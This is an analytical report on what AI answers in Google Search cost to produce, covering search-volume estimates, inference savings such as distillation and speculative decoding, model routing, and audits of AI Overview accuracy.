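Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put ChatGPT's cost at a couple of cents or more per conversation. A conversation usually contains several responses, so his figure is weaker support for Hennessy's ratio than it seems. Six responses at 0.36 cents each come to just over 2 cents. Richard Socher, who ran the smaller search company You.com, gave the only figure from a company already paying for AI chat in its search engine. Adding AI chat, along with charts, videos and other features, had raised You.com's expenses by 30 to 50 percent. That increase is in the company's total expenses, so it can't be converted into a ratio per query, but it is far from a tenfold increase in the cost of running a search engine.

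The cost of an AI answer relative to a keyword search varies widely. In the worked examples, a short overview costs about as much as the keyword search it accompanies, and an AI Mode answer on Hydrogen costs more than 30 times as much.

### How many searches Google handles

The $36 billion depends directly on the 10 trillion searches, a figure that Patel and Ahmad attributed only to "our sources". Google had given no precise number for years. Its 2012 figure of 100 billion searches a month implied 1.2 trillion a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. From 2016 Google said only that it handled "trillions", which Search Engine Land took to mean at least 2 trillion.

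In early 2025 Google gave a new figure of more than 5 trillion searches a year, in a post by Vidhya Srinivasan, who ran its advertising and commerce business. The Keyword's *Google processes over 5 trillion searches annually* traced the figure to internal data from January 2025. That makes about 14 billion searches a day, or 160,000 a second, half the rate Patel and Ahmad used for 2022. The growth since 2016 can't be calculated because that year's figure of 2 trillion was only a minimum, though The Keyword called the increase a major jump.

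Google repeated the figure of "over 5 trillion" searches a year late in 2025, in Think with Google's *What the breakout Search trends of 2025 mean for your marketing strategy*. Dan Taylor, a Google vice president for advertising, gave about 5 trillion at a briefing described in the Daily Tribune's *Google supercharges search and ads* (2026), and said the number of searches was still growing. The current total is therefore probably higher, and the January 2025 data can't include AI Mode, which launched that May. Search Engine Land also mentions an estimate of 5.9 trillion in connection with the marketing researcher Rand Fishkin. That is close to the figure Aral and colleagues use, which is 16 billion searches a day, or 5.8 trillion a year.

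Google has never published the total for 2022, the year Patel and Ahmad were describing. If searches were growing, it was lower than the 2025 total, and Morgan Stanley's 3.3 trillion is a reasonable guess. Keeping the cost of a response at 0.36 cents and changing only the number of searches gives very different results:

| Searches a year | Origin of the figure | Search revenue per query, 2022 | ChatGPT on every search | Share of services profit lost |
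|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 trillion | Patel and Ahmad, for 2022 | 1.6¢ | $36bn | 65% |
| 5 trillion | Google, January 2025 | 3.2¢ | $18bn | 32% |
| 3.3 trillion | Morgan Stanley, for 2022 | 4.9¢ | $12bn | 21% |

A lower search count means Google has fewer answers to pay for and earns more from each search. Patel and Ahmad warned that search would become very unprofitable unless a language model cost well under 0.5 cents per query. At 3.3 trillion searches, their own method gives a limit of about 1.7 cents. Their estimate that ChatGPT costs 0.36 cents per query doesn't depend on Google's traffic, so it can be roughly right even though their $36 billion prediction was at least double what it should have been.

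### What Google has said about the cost since

In May 2026 Robby Stein, the Google vice president who leads its core search products, reportedly said that AI search still costs much more to run than traditional search. The report comes from gentic.news' *Google Search VP*, an article labelled as AI-generated. Its only source is an interview by the X user @kimmonismus at Google's I/O conference, and it paraphrases Stein's remark rather than quoting it. PulseAugur's *Google Search Head Details AI Overviews and AI Mode Future*, an entry on a news aggregator, describes the same interview, so the interview almost certainly took place, but the entry does not mention cost.

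The remark is plausible, though its wording is unconfirmed. According to gentic.news, AI Mode costs more because it breaks complex questions into several searches, which matches Google's descriptions of query fan-out. But the article contains no figure for the difference, so "much more" could mean twice the cost or thirty times.

Google has never disclosed what an AI answer or a keyword search costs. It has not published the number of tokens in a typical AI Overview or the number of searches behind a typical AI Mode answer. It has announced the energy used by a typical Gemini prompt and percentage cuts in the cost of its answers, but neither can be converted to cents per answer without a starting figure.

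Users can no longer easily see which model answered them, either. In November 2026 Google removed the Gemini model's name from the top of the AI Mode page (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*). That month it also opened Carbon, previously reserved for its most expensive subscription, to Pro subscribers. At December's list prices, the AI Mode answer in the example would cost 2.8 cents on Flash-Lite, 6.3 cents on Hydrogen and 14.2 cents on Carbon.

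## How the cost of an answer has been reduced

A chip that runs language models can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. Its processors can do hundreds of trillions of operations a second, but its memory delivers only trillions of bytes a second (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024, *Looking back at speculative decoding*). The chip could therefore do hundreds of operations on each byte it fetches, but a language model needs only a few. A large model may have to read about a terabyte of parameters for every token it writes, and the processors spend most of that time waiting for data.

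If a model has 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and runs on a group of chips whose memory delivers 10 trillion bytes a second, each pass through the model reads 200 billion bytes and takes 20 milliseconds. At one token per pass, an answer of 350 tokens takes 7 seconds. Most ways of cutting the cost either reduce the bytes read in each pass or produce more than one token per pass.

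### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Engineers run the teacher on a large set of prompts, which for a search engine would be questions paired with retrieved passages. They record its answers and often the probability it gave to each possible next token. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a model might continue "The most well known movie director is" with "Steven" 70 percent of the time and "Quentin" 30 percent. The student learns more from these two probabilities than from the word "Steven" alone. If the student's probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, training adjusts its parameters to bring them closer to 70 and 30, and repeats this over many millions of tokens.

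Only the student runs when people search. If it has 10 billion parameters, each pass reads a tenth as many bytes, and the 7-second answer takes 0.7 seconds. Distillation is also a one-time expense. At 5 cents each, 10 million teacher answers would cost $500,000. Google shows nearly 7 billion AI Overviews a day, so saving a hundredth of a cent on each would recover that cost in less than a day. The student is usually less capable than the teacher, but writing a short answer from supplied passages requires less general knowledge than most tasks.

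In October 2026 Alphabet was developing distilled versions of its models, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of Alphabet's earnings call. Pichai said on the call that the company would soon have more efficient models to deploy to billions of users. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which became the default in AI Mode two weeks later, may be one of them.

A large model can also use only part of itself for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. If 10 billion of the 100 billion parameters are active, each pass reads about as many parameters as a pass through the small student. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared models that anyone can download and found that mixture-of-experts models offered much of the best value at moderate and high cost. Conventional models were cheaper at the lowest levels of accuracy.

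### Lower precision

Engineers can also store each parameter less precisely. A parameter held in 16 bits takes two bytes, while one held in 8 bits takes one byte but can have only 256 different values. If a group of parameters lies between -1.27 and 1.27, the software divides that range into steps of 0.01 and stores each parameter as a number of steps. A parameter of 0.8137 is stored as 81, which the chip later reads as 0.81.

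With 8 bits per parameter, the model in the example now reads 100 billion bytes in each pass, and the answer takes 3.5 seconds. Smaller numbers also need simpler circuits to multiply, so a chip can do more operations a second. Rounding the parameters introduces errors, but these go in both directions and largely cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products. With 4 bits, the reading time halves again, but each parameter can have only 16 values, so the errors are much larger.

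### Batching

Batching lets the chips fetch the parameters once and use them to calculate the next token for several users' answers, say 32. Each user still waits 7 seconds, but the chips generate 32 answers in that time, so each answer uses 1/32 of their capacity. The gain shrinks once the processors are fully busy. Having to fetch separate intermediate results for each conversation also reduces it.

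If the software starts 32 answers together and waits for the longest, places in the batch stay empty after the shorter ones finish. Serving software therefore gives each empty place to the next query immediately. A search engine with few users may have to delay queries to fill a batch. Google has less need to, because 7 billion AI Overviews a day is about 80,000 a second. A company with a lot of traffic can therefore run the same model more cheaply than a small rival.

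### Stored answers and shared prompts

An engine can avoid running the model by reusing a stored answer to the same question. The saving depends on how often people repeat the question before the stored answer expires. If they repeat it *m* times on average, one run of the model serves 1 + *m* searches, and the engine avoids *m* ÷ (1 + *m*) of the runs.

| How often people ask the question | Runs avoided if the engine keeps answers for an hour | Runs avoided if it keeps them for a day |
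|---|---|---|
| Once every ten days | 0.4% | 9% |
| Twice a day | 8% | 67% |
| 24 times a day | 50% | 96% |
| 240 times a day | 91% | 99.6% |

Suppose a quarter of an engine's AI answers go to questions that people ask 240 times a day, and the rest to questions that come up once every ten days. Storing each answer and reusing it for an hour would avoid about 23 percent of model runs, nearly all of them for the popular questions. Reusing answers across questions that have the same meaning but different wording would avoid more runs, but might give someone the answer to a slightly different question.

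The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected almost never repeated the previous day's text, so Google can't be reusing many stored answers for a whole day, though it could reuse them for an hour. Reuse probably helps less in AI Mode, where queries are three times as long as traditional searches and nearly one in six use voice or images, according to Pichai in the *Q4 earnings call*. Two people are therefore less likely to ask exactly the same thing.

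A search engine can save money by reusing calculations for text that its prompts share, even when the questions differ. As a model processes its input, it calculates intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If every query starts with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions, the engine can calculate their results once, keep them in memory, and start each new query at token 1,001. It can reuse results only up to the first token that differs, so engineers put the fixed instructions first and the question and web passages after them.

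The short AI Overview with 4,000 input tokens would cost 0.21 cents at list prices. Reusing 1,000 of those tokens would save up to 0.03 cents, or about 14 percent. The potential saving is larger for a follow-up question in AI Mode. If the results from the previous turn are still in memory, the model does not have to process its 20,000 input tokens again, which would cost 3 cents at Hydrogen's list price.

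### Speculative decoding

Some tokens are much easier to produce than others. Leviathan and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the square root of 7 by repeating the phrase and then giving the number, 2.646. A small model can copy the "7" from the question, but the digits of the answer are harder. Speculative decoding lets a small model produce the easy tokens without changing what the large model would have written.

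1. A small draft model writes the next four tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all four in a single pass and calculates its own probabilities for each position, and for the one after them.
3. The software checks the drafted tokens from left to right. It accepts a token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's figure divided by the draft model's.
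4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and chooses a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had rated too low.
5. If it accepts all four, it adds a fifth token from the large model's probabilities. Then the cycle starts again.

The film director example shows why the output stays the same. The large model gives "Steven" 70 percent and "Quentin" 30 percent. Suppose the draft model gives them 90 and 10. When the draft model writes "Steven", the software accepts it seven times out of nine and otherwise replaces it with "Quentin". "Steven" is therefore accepted in 70 percent of all cases and replaced in 20 percent. In the remaining 10 percent, the draft model writes "Quentin", which the software always accepts. "Quentin" therefore appears 30 percent of the time, as it would if the large model worked alone. In this example, the software accepts 80 percent of the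 drafted tokens.

With four drafted tokens and an 80 percent chance of accepting each, one pass of the large model yields 3.36 tokens on average. The first token is certain, because the software either accepts the draft or replaces it. A second token follows only if it accepts the first draft, which has a probability of 0.8. A third requires two acceptances in a row, and so on:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36

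An answer of 350 tokens now takes about 104 passes of the large model. The draft model also takes time, which reduces the gain. If each drafted token takes 5 percent as long as a pass of the large model, a cycle with four drafted tokens takes as long as 1.2 passes, and writing is 2.8 times as fast. With an acceptance rate of 50 percent, it would be only 1.6 times as fast. Doubling the draft to eight tokens at 80 percent acceptance raises the speed-up only to 3.1 times, because the software usually rejects a token before the end of the draft.

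Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter translation model about three times as fast by pairing it with a 60-million-parameter draft model. LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025) describes an alternative on Google's cloud platform, which attaches a small drafting component, 2 to 5 percent of the large model's size, to the large model's internal layers. The model then generates text two to three times as fast.

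Google's later work reduces drafting time and the number of rejections. *Supercharging LLM inference on Google TPUs* (Yu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports a threefold speed-up from drafting tokens together instead of one by one. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Google Research — A New Era of Innovation* (2026), a third-party summary of a Google announcement, Google has also started drafting several possible continuations at once and has changed how the software checks them, so that it accepts more tokens in each step.

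Generating output three times faster cuts the cost of an answer by less than two-thirds, because the cost of the input stays the same. Output accounts for 0.09 of the 0.21 cents that the short overview costs. If that price included no saving from speculative decoding, cutting the output cost to a third would reduce the total to 0.15 cents, a saving of 29 percent.

Speculative decoding and batching also use the same spare processing power, so an engine can't get the full savings from both. In the example, the large model processes five positions for every 3.36 tokens it keeps, which is about 50% more arithmetic per token. The extra arithmetic adds little time when the processors would otherwise wait for memory, but it slows everyone's answers if a large batch already keeps the processors busy.

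### Chips built for inference

Memory limits inference more than arithmetic does, so a chip that fetches data faster can generate tokens faster even if its arithmetic is no faster. In April 2026 Google introduced separate TPUs for training and for inference. Pichai (2026) said in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* that the inference chip, TPU 8i, delivers 80 percent better performance per dollar than the previous generation. The same work would then cost 1 ÷ 1.8 as much, or 44 percent less. Pichai did not say which model or task the comparison used.

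The improvement is not limited to Google. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, includes a November 2026 estimate based on chip sales and an inference benchmark. It found that the capacity to run AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The chips in use could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this kind of inference per unit of raw computing power as a year before.

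### What Google says about AI Overviews

Google has confirmed that AI Overviews use speculative decoding. Leviathan and colleagues at Google wrote in December 2024 that the method produced results faster at the same quality and was still a significant part of the optimisations. They said Google continually applies new techniques to AI Overviews, but did not name them.

On earnings calls, Google attributes its savings to "hardware, engineering, and technical breakthroughs". A person who had worked on search at Google told The Information that the company had tried models of different sizes for different types of query, according to *Google SGE AI Answers Now Cost 80% Less To Generate* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2024). *Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025) describes how Google researchers have since combined that approach with speculative decoding.

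Google has reported its progress mainly as percentages.

| Date | What Google measured | Change | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Machine cost of answers in the Search Generative Experience | Down 80% | First version, about a year earlier |
| October 2024 | Machine cost per query with an AI Overview | Down more than 90% | Start of testing, 18 months earlier |
| February 2026 | Unit cost of running Gemini | Down 78% | Over 2025 |
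| April 2026 | Cost of "core AI responses" in Search | Down more than 30% | Switch to Gemini 3 |
| July 2026 | Cost of AI Mode responses | Lowest since launch, no figure | Launch in May 2025 |

The April and October 2024 figures have the same starting point, so they can be compared. If an answer cost 100 units at first, it cost about 20 in April 2024 and less than 10 by Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024) on 29 October. The cost roughly halved in about six months, during which Google made AI Overviews available to everyone in the United States.

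The saving in cents depends on the starting cost. If the first answers cost 0.36 cents each, which is Patel and Ahmad's estimate for ChatGPT, a 90 percent cut would leave 0.036 cents. If they cost 2 cents each, as Hennessy's and Morgan Stanley's figures together suggest, it would leave 0.2 cents.

The average cost could also have fallen without the same answer becoming cheaper to write, if Google wrote shorter answers or used small models for easy questions. Pichai (2024) said that the custom Gemini model behind AI Overviews had doubled in size while costs fell, so Google probably didn't just keep shrinking the model. But Google released Gemini in December 2023, months after testing began, so the doubling can't cover the whole 18 months.

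The 78 percent figure covers Gemini as a whole, including the Gemini app and the models that Google sells to developers. Pichai attributed the fall partly to better utilisation. For example, keeping chips busy 75 percent of the time instead of 50 would cut the unit cost by a third without any change to the model or the chips.

The April 2026 figure measures costs only after the switch to Gemini 3, so it leaves out any increase the switch caused. If Gemini 3 cost 43 percent more to run than the previous model, a 30 percent cut would have returned the cost to its earlier level. AI Overviews moved to Gemini 3 in late January, so their cost fell 30 percent in about three months.

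Combining the cuts of 90, 78 and 30 percent, which would leave 1.5 percent of the original cost, does not give a reliable total. The second cut applies to different products from the first, no figure covers the last two months of 2024, and the third cut starts from a new model.

In July 2026 Pichai credited the low cost of AI Mode to engineering and hardware, and said Google had achieved it while adding more advanced capabilities. This is good evidence that AI Mode answers did not become steadily more expensive in their first year. But he said this before Gemini 4 Hydrogen became the default model in November, and Hydrogen may be cheaper or more expensive to run than the model it replaced.

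### Token prices for models of equal ability

Public prices give an outside check on how fast inference has become cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 three years later. The price fell by a factor of about four each year, but the median model of 2026 is a different product from that of 2023.

Researchers can hold ability constant by choosing a test score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues also counted the tokens each model used to complete the test, because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell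 5 to 10 times a year. Better algorithms accounted for a fall of about threefold a year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition accounted for the rest.

Prices have recently fallen much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 prices for 3,208 models and estimated the models' ability from 4,605 test scores. For models of the same ability, the price per token fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's alternative estimates, which treat errors in the test scores differently or include different tests, range from 29 to 59 percent.

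| Source | Period | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | 2023 to 2026 | Median price, any ability | About 4 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of reaching a given test score | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Cheapest token from a capable model | 1.6 to 2.3 times |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | All models, at constant ability | 1.7 times |

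Part of the gap comes from the method. Gundlach and colleagues' main result follows models that offered the best value when they appeared, and prices fell almost half as fast across all models. Zhu's index averages the whole market, including older models whose prices barely moved. But even the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data only halved about once a year, so the later period probably explains part of the gap too. The index fell by more than half during 2025, mostly in months when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared, but did not fall between January and July 2026.

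Costs can keep falling while prices stay flat. Google reported its 30 percent cut in the cost of search answers during those same months. In July Pichai said that Google still could not meet demand for its models, and a company that sells everything it can produce has little reason to pass on savings. Google's unit costs had also fallen faster than market prices in 2025, by a factor of about 4.5, although that figure doesn't adjust for changes in the models' ability.

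The number of tokens in an answer can grow faster than the price per token falls. If the price drops by 40 percent and an answer uses twice as many tokens, the answer costs 20 percent more. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, though the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Both analyses compare tasks of fixed difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a test on the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers made the models larger and had them reason for longer.

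## The trade-off between the quality of an answer and its expense

When inference gets cheaper, a search company can keep the savings or spend them on better answers. For each query, its search engine determines whether to generate an AI answer, which model to use, how many pages the model reads and how long it reasons.

Some of these improvements cost more than an entire basic answer. At Google's list prices, having Gemini 4 Hydrogen read five more 500-token passages would cost 0.38 cents, and having it generate another 1,000 reasoning tokens would cost 0.75 cents. The short Flash-Lite AI Overview priced earlier cost 0.21 cents in total.

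The engine also has to respond quickly. If a model generates 200 tokens a second, 1,500 reasoning tokens delay the answer by 7.5 seconds. Pichai said in April 2026 that Google had cut the response time of Search by more than 35 percent in five years while adding AI features to the results page. When Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default model in AI Mode in December 2025, it promised the reasoning of Gemini 3 "at the speed you expect of Search". Small models are faster and cheaper, so outsiders often can't tell whether Google chose one to save time or to save money.

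### When Google shows no AI Overview

Google's published rules, which Xu and colleagues quote, require an AI Overview to add something to the ordinary results, and require Google to have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Cost is not one of the conditions. But Google doesn't publish the level of confidence it requires, so it could change that level for any reason, including expense.

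Withholding an answer saves money and avoids errors. Grossman and colleagues found signs that Google withholds answers about recent news. In December 2025, AI Overviews appeared on 4.8 percent of queries that had started trending within the previous five days, and on 12.7 percent of those that had been trending for longer. Grossman and colleagues suggest that Google may withhold them while few reliable sources agree on what happened.

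The safeguard sometimes fails. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua". The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one made that claim, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

### Sending hard queries to a better model

Engines can also vary the model from query to query, which engineers call routing. Suppose an engine has a small model that costs 0.05 cents per answer and a large one that costs 0.5 cents. The small model gets 4 percent of easy queries and 30 percent of hard ones wrong, while the large model gets 3 percent and 15 percent wrong. One query in five is hard.

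The small model gets 9.2 percent of answers wrong if it handles every query (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30), while the large model gets 5.4 percent wrong at ten times the cost. Sending only the hard queries to the large model leaves 6.2 percent wrong and costs 0.14 cents per query. This achieves 79 percent of the possible improvement (3.0 of 3.8 percentage points) for 20 percent of the extra cost.

| Policy | Cost per query | Wrong answers per 100 queries | Queries that get an answer |
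|---|---|---|---|
| Small model for every query | 0.05¢ | 9.2 | 100% |
| Large model for hard queries only | 0.14¢ | 6.2 | 100% |
| The same, with some queries misjudged | 0.16¢ | 6.7 | 100% |
| Large model for every query | 0.50¢ | 5.4 | 100% |
| Small model for easy queries, no answer for hard ones | 0.04¢ | 3.2 | 80% |

The large model costs 0.45 cents more per query, whether the query is hard or easy. It prevents 15 errors per 100 hard queries, at 3 cents per error prevented, but only one per 100 easy queries, at 45 cents. If Google's 7 billion AI Overviews a day followed this example, using the large model for the easy queries as well would prevent another 56 million errors a day and cost another $25 million a day.

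Routing works only if the engine can identify hard queries before answering them. If it picked a fifth of its queries at random for the large model, it would get only a fifth of the improvement. If it instead misclassified a fifth of the hard queries as easy and a tenth of the easy queries as hard, as in the table's third row, it would get 65 percent of the improvement for 24 percent of the extra cost. The question about the boxing match shows why such errors are likely. It looks easy because it is short and asks for a single name, but the right response was that the fight had not happened yet.

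### Who gets the stronger model

Google routes queries to different models by difficulty, and has also routed them by whether the user pays. In November 2025 it announced that it would send paying subscribers' most challenging questions to Gemini 3, then its most capable model, and keep using faster models for simpler tasks. Google extended this routing to AI Overviews in January 2026, for subscribers searching in English, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026). For about the next week and a half, a subscriber and a non-subscriber who asked the same hard question could get answers from different models.

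Later that month, Google's *Just ask anything* announced Gemini 3 as the default model for AI Overviews worldwide. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* predicted that the summaries would become more credible and relevant. But the Gemini 3 family included the cheaper Flash as well as Pro, so free users did not necessarily get the model that subscribers had been getting for hard questions.

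The same division exists in AI Mode today. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* that Hydrogen is the default for everyone, but only Pro and Ultra subscribers can use Gemini 4 Neon, the latest model. The restriction suggests that the strongest models are too expensive, or the chips too scarce, to offer to everyone, but Google may also want to give people a reason to subscribe.

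### FastSearch

The quality of an answer also depends on the pages the engine retrieves. In the antitrust case against Google, a Microsoft witness testified that AI products treat search results as fact, so bad results produce bad answers. OpenAI built its own index because it had trouble with the quality of outside search providers.

Google grounds its Gemini models with a system called FastSearch, according to the remedies opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). FastSearch uses RankEmbed ranking signals to produce a shortened list of results for the model to read. It is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality than fully ranked results. The court relied on testimony from Reid, the head of Google Search, who had little reason to understate the system's quality.

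FastSearch is the clearest documented case of Google accepting lower quality in a component of its AI products. The court described the benefit as speed and did not mention cost, though retrieving fewer documents presumably saves some money too. The testimony concerned Gemini models in general, and AI Overviews run on a Gemini model, so they may also use FastSearch.

Lower-quality retrieval doesn't necessarily produce worse answers. A person may open only the first link or two, so the order of the links matters a lot, while a model can read every passage it receives and ignore the irrelevant ones. Tech Policy Press took the court's description as a sign that grounding may need only a smaller set of good websites.

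AI Overviews seem to find their sources differently from ordinary search. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8 percent of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Either FastSearch or query fan-out, in which the engine searches for phrases the user never typed, could explain this. The sources missing from the first page were slightly more credible than the others, so there is no sign that this way of choosing sources lowered their quality.

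### How often AI Overviews are wrong

Researchers measure an answer's accuracy separately from whether the pages it links to support it, because a correct answer can lack that support and an answer that faithfully repeats a page can be wrong.

In the best-known accuracy test, which the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times, software entered questions from SimpleQA, a collection of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers, into Google. The language model GPT-5 judged whether each AI Overview contained the right answer. The Decoder reported that the overviews were correct 85 percent of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91 percent in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3.

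Oumi also used another model, built for the purpose, to check whether the passages an overview linked to supported each of its claims. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 67 percent of 4,876 claims were supported. Of the 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3, 39 percent had the right answer and support for every claim, and 52 percent had the right answer but at least one unsupported claim. The New York Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald, points out that unsupported claims make the answers hard to check.

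These figures probably overstate the error rate for ordinary searches. Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for, which is a good objection because OpenAI chose the questions to be difficult. Google also objected that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers. This matters less, because each Gemini model's score on SimpleQA is within about 3 points of its score on a corrected version that Google prefers. Oumi's software also searched again, several times if necessary, when no AI Overview appeared, so some of the answers it judged may be ones that Google usually withholds.

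Xu and colleagues measured support on a much larger scale, using the AI Overviews from their 2026 sample of trending searches. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each one with the full text of the cited pages. It found that 11.0 percent of the claims lacked support:

- The cited pages did not mention 7.0 percent of the claims. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, but none of its sources named that site.
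- A cited page contradicted 2.7 percent. One overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would only loop around it.
- The cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4 percent, such as whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024.

Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had rated the overview too favorably.

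The software could not read pages on social media and video sites, so it counted a claim as unsupported when the evidence was in a YouTube video. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a site were supported there, the rate would fall to 5.3 percent. Weather searches also inflated the rate. Google may have shown the right temperature, but the forecast page had changed by the time the software read it.

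The average overview contained 13 claims, so even a low error rate per claim affects many overviews. The unsupported claims were concentrated in a smaller number of overviews, since 42 percent had none, compared with about 22 percent if these claims were spread at random. In 2.7 percent of overviews, more than half of the claims lacked support.

| Test | Date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
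| Oumi | October 2025 | Right answer to a difficult factual question | 85% |
| Oumi | February 2026 | Right answer to a difficult factual question | 91% |
| Oumi | February 2026 | Claims backed by the linked passage | 67% |
| Oumi | February 2026 | Right answer and every claim backed | 39% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Claims backed by the full cited pages | 89% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Overviews with every claim backed | 42% |

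The gap between 67 and 89 percent probably comes mostly from differences in method. Oumi compared claims with the short passages that Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues searched the whole page. The questions also differed, since SimpleQA questions cover obscure facts and Xu and colleagues used popular searches.

Neither test shows whether people would have been better informed by ordinary results, which also contain mistakes. Xu and colleagues partly compare the sources behind each, using credibility scores from 0 to 1 that combine ratings of news sites by experts and the public. Sources cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, while all the links on the first page averaged 0.61. But within the same searches, the top link scored 0.78 and the overview's sources 0.74. The AI answer therefore draws on slightly less credible sources than someone would have seen by reading only the top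 link.

Grossman and colleagues did not measure accuracy in their benchmark of 11,500 queries, but they ran a smaller test of how stable the sources were. When they ran the same search twice, the two lists of sources in the AI Overviews had a similarity of 0.69, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.86 for ordinary results. After trivial changes to the query, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", the similarity fell to 0.49 for AI Overviews and 0.74 for ordinary results. Overviews with different sources also tended to have different text, so two people who ask the same thing can get noticeably different answers.

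Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts and rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "unacceptable risk" for children, partly because of inaccurate answers (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). Google disputed the findings. Australian researchers found that AI Overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories (Ramsay, 2026, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*). Both studies looked for problems in sensitive subjects, so they don't measure how often problems occur in ordinary searches.

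### Whether engines spend too little on accuracy

A search engine pays for the computing behind an answer, but the person who believes a wrong answer bears most of the harm. The engine may therefore spend less on accuracy than would be best for the two of them together.

In the routing example, preventing an error on a hard query costs 3 cents. Suppose each error wastes 10 cents' worth of the user's time but costs the engine only 1 cent, because a few annoyed users search less. The large model would be worth using on hard queries, since it prevents 11 cents of harm for 3 cents. But the engine would spend 3 cents to save 1, so it uses the small model for everything. Preventing an error on an easy query costs 45 cents, which is more than the harm the error does, so even an engine run only for its users' benefit would not pay to prevent those errors.

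The argument depends on errors doing the engine little harm, but a company that relies on people coming back has reason to worry about its reputation. Shortly after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, it faced widespread ridicule because the feature had told people to eat glue and rocks. Fortune (2025) still mentioned this 18 months later in its report on the release of Gemini 3.

Reputation protects users only against mistakes they notice, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell when a cited page contradicts it. In a randomised field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, people who saw AI Overviews were no more satisfied with their searches than people who did not, which suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to quality.

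Competition could also make errors more expensive, if people who get bad answers can easily switch. Mehta wrote that new AI products "pose a threat to the primacy of traditional internet search", as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. But he had also ruled that Google was a monopolist that had acted to maintain its monopoly. People who use Google because it is the default on their phone are less likely to compare its accuracy with a rival's.

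Courts can make the engine pay for its errors more directly. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). In the example above, the engine would use the large model for hard queries if liability added more than 2 cents to its average loss per error. Most wrong answers, such as a mistaken film date, cause too little harm for anyone to sue, so liability is likely to improve accuracy mainly where errors are serious.

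Google seems to take more care on topics where mistakes matter most. The cited pages supported 94.8 percent of the claims about health and 93.7 percent of those about politics, compared with 89 percent overall. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign of deliberate design. But health searches may lead to clearer and more reliable pages, which would produce the same pattern without extra spending by Google.

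### Whether saving money causes the errors

No audit described here shows that AI Overviews make mistakes because Google is saving money, though several findings fit that explanation.

The best evidence that the model affects answer quality comes from Oumi's comparison of Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on the same 158 questions. The share of correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent, so a better model could have avoided some of the earlier errors. The gain is only about eight questions, however, and nobody outside Google knows whether Gemini 3 cost more to run. The share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent, or by about 22 questions, so a better model doesn't improve every kind of quality.

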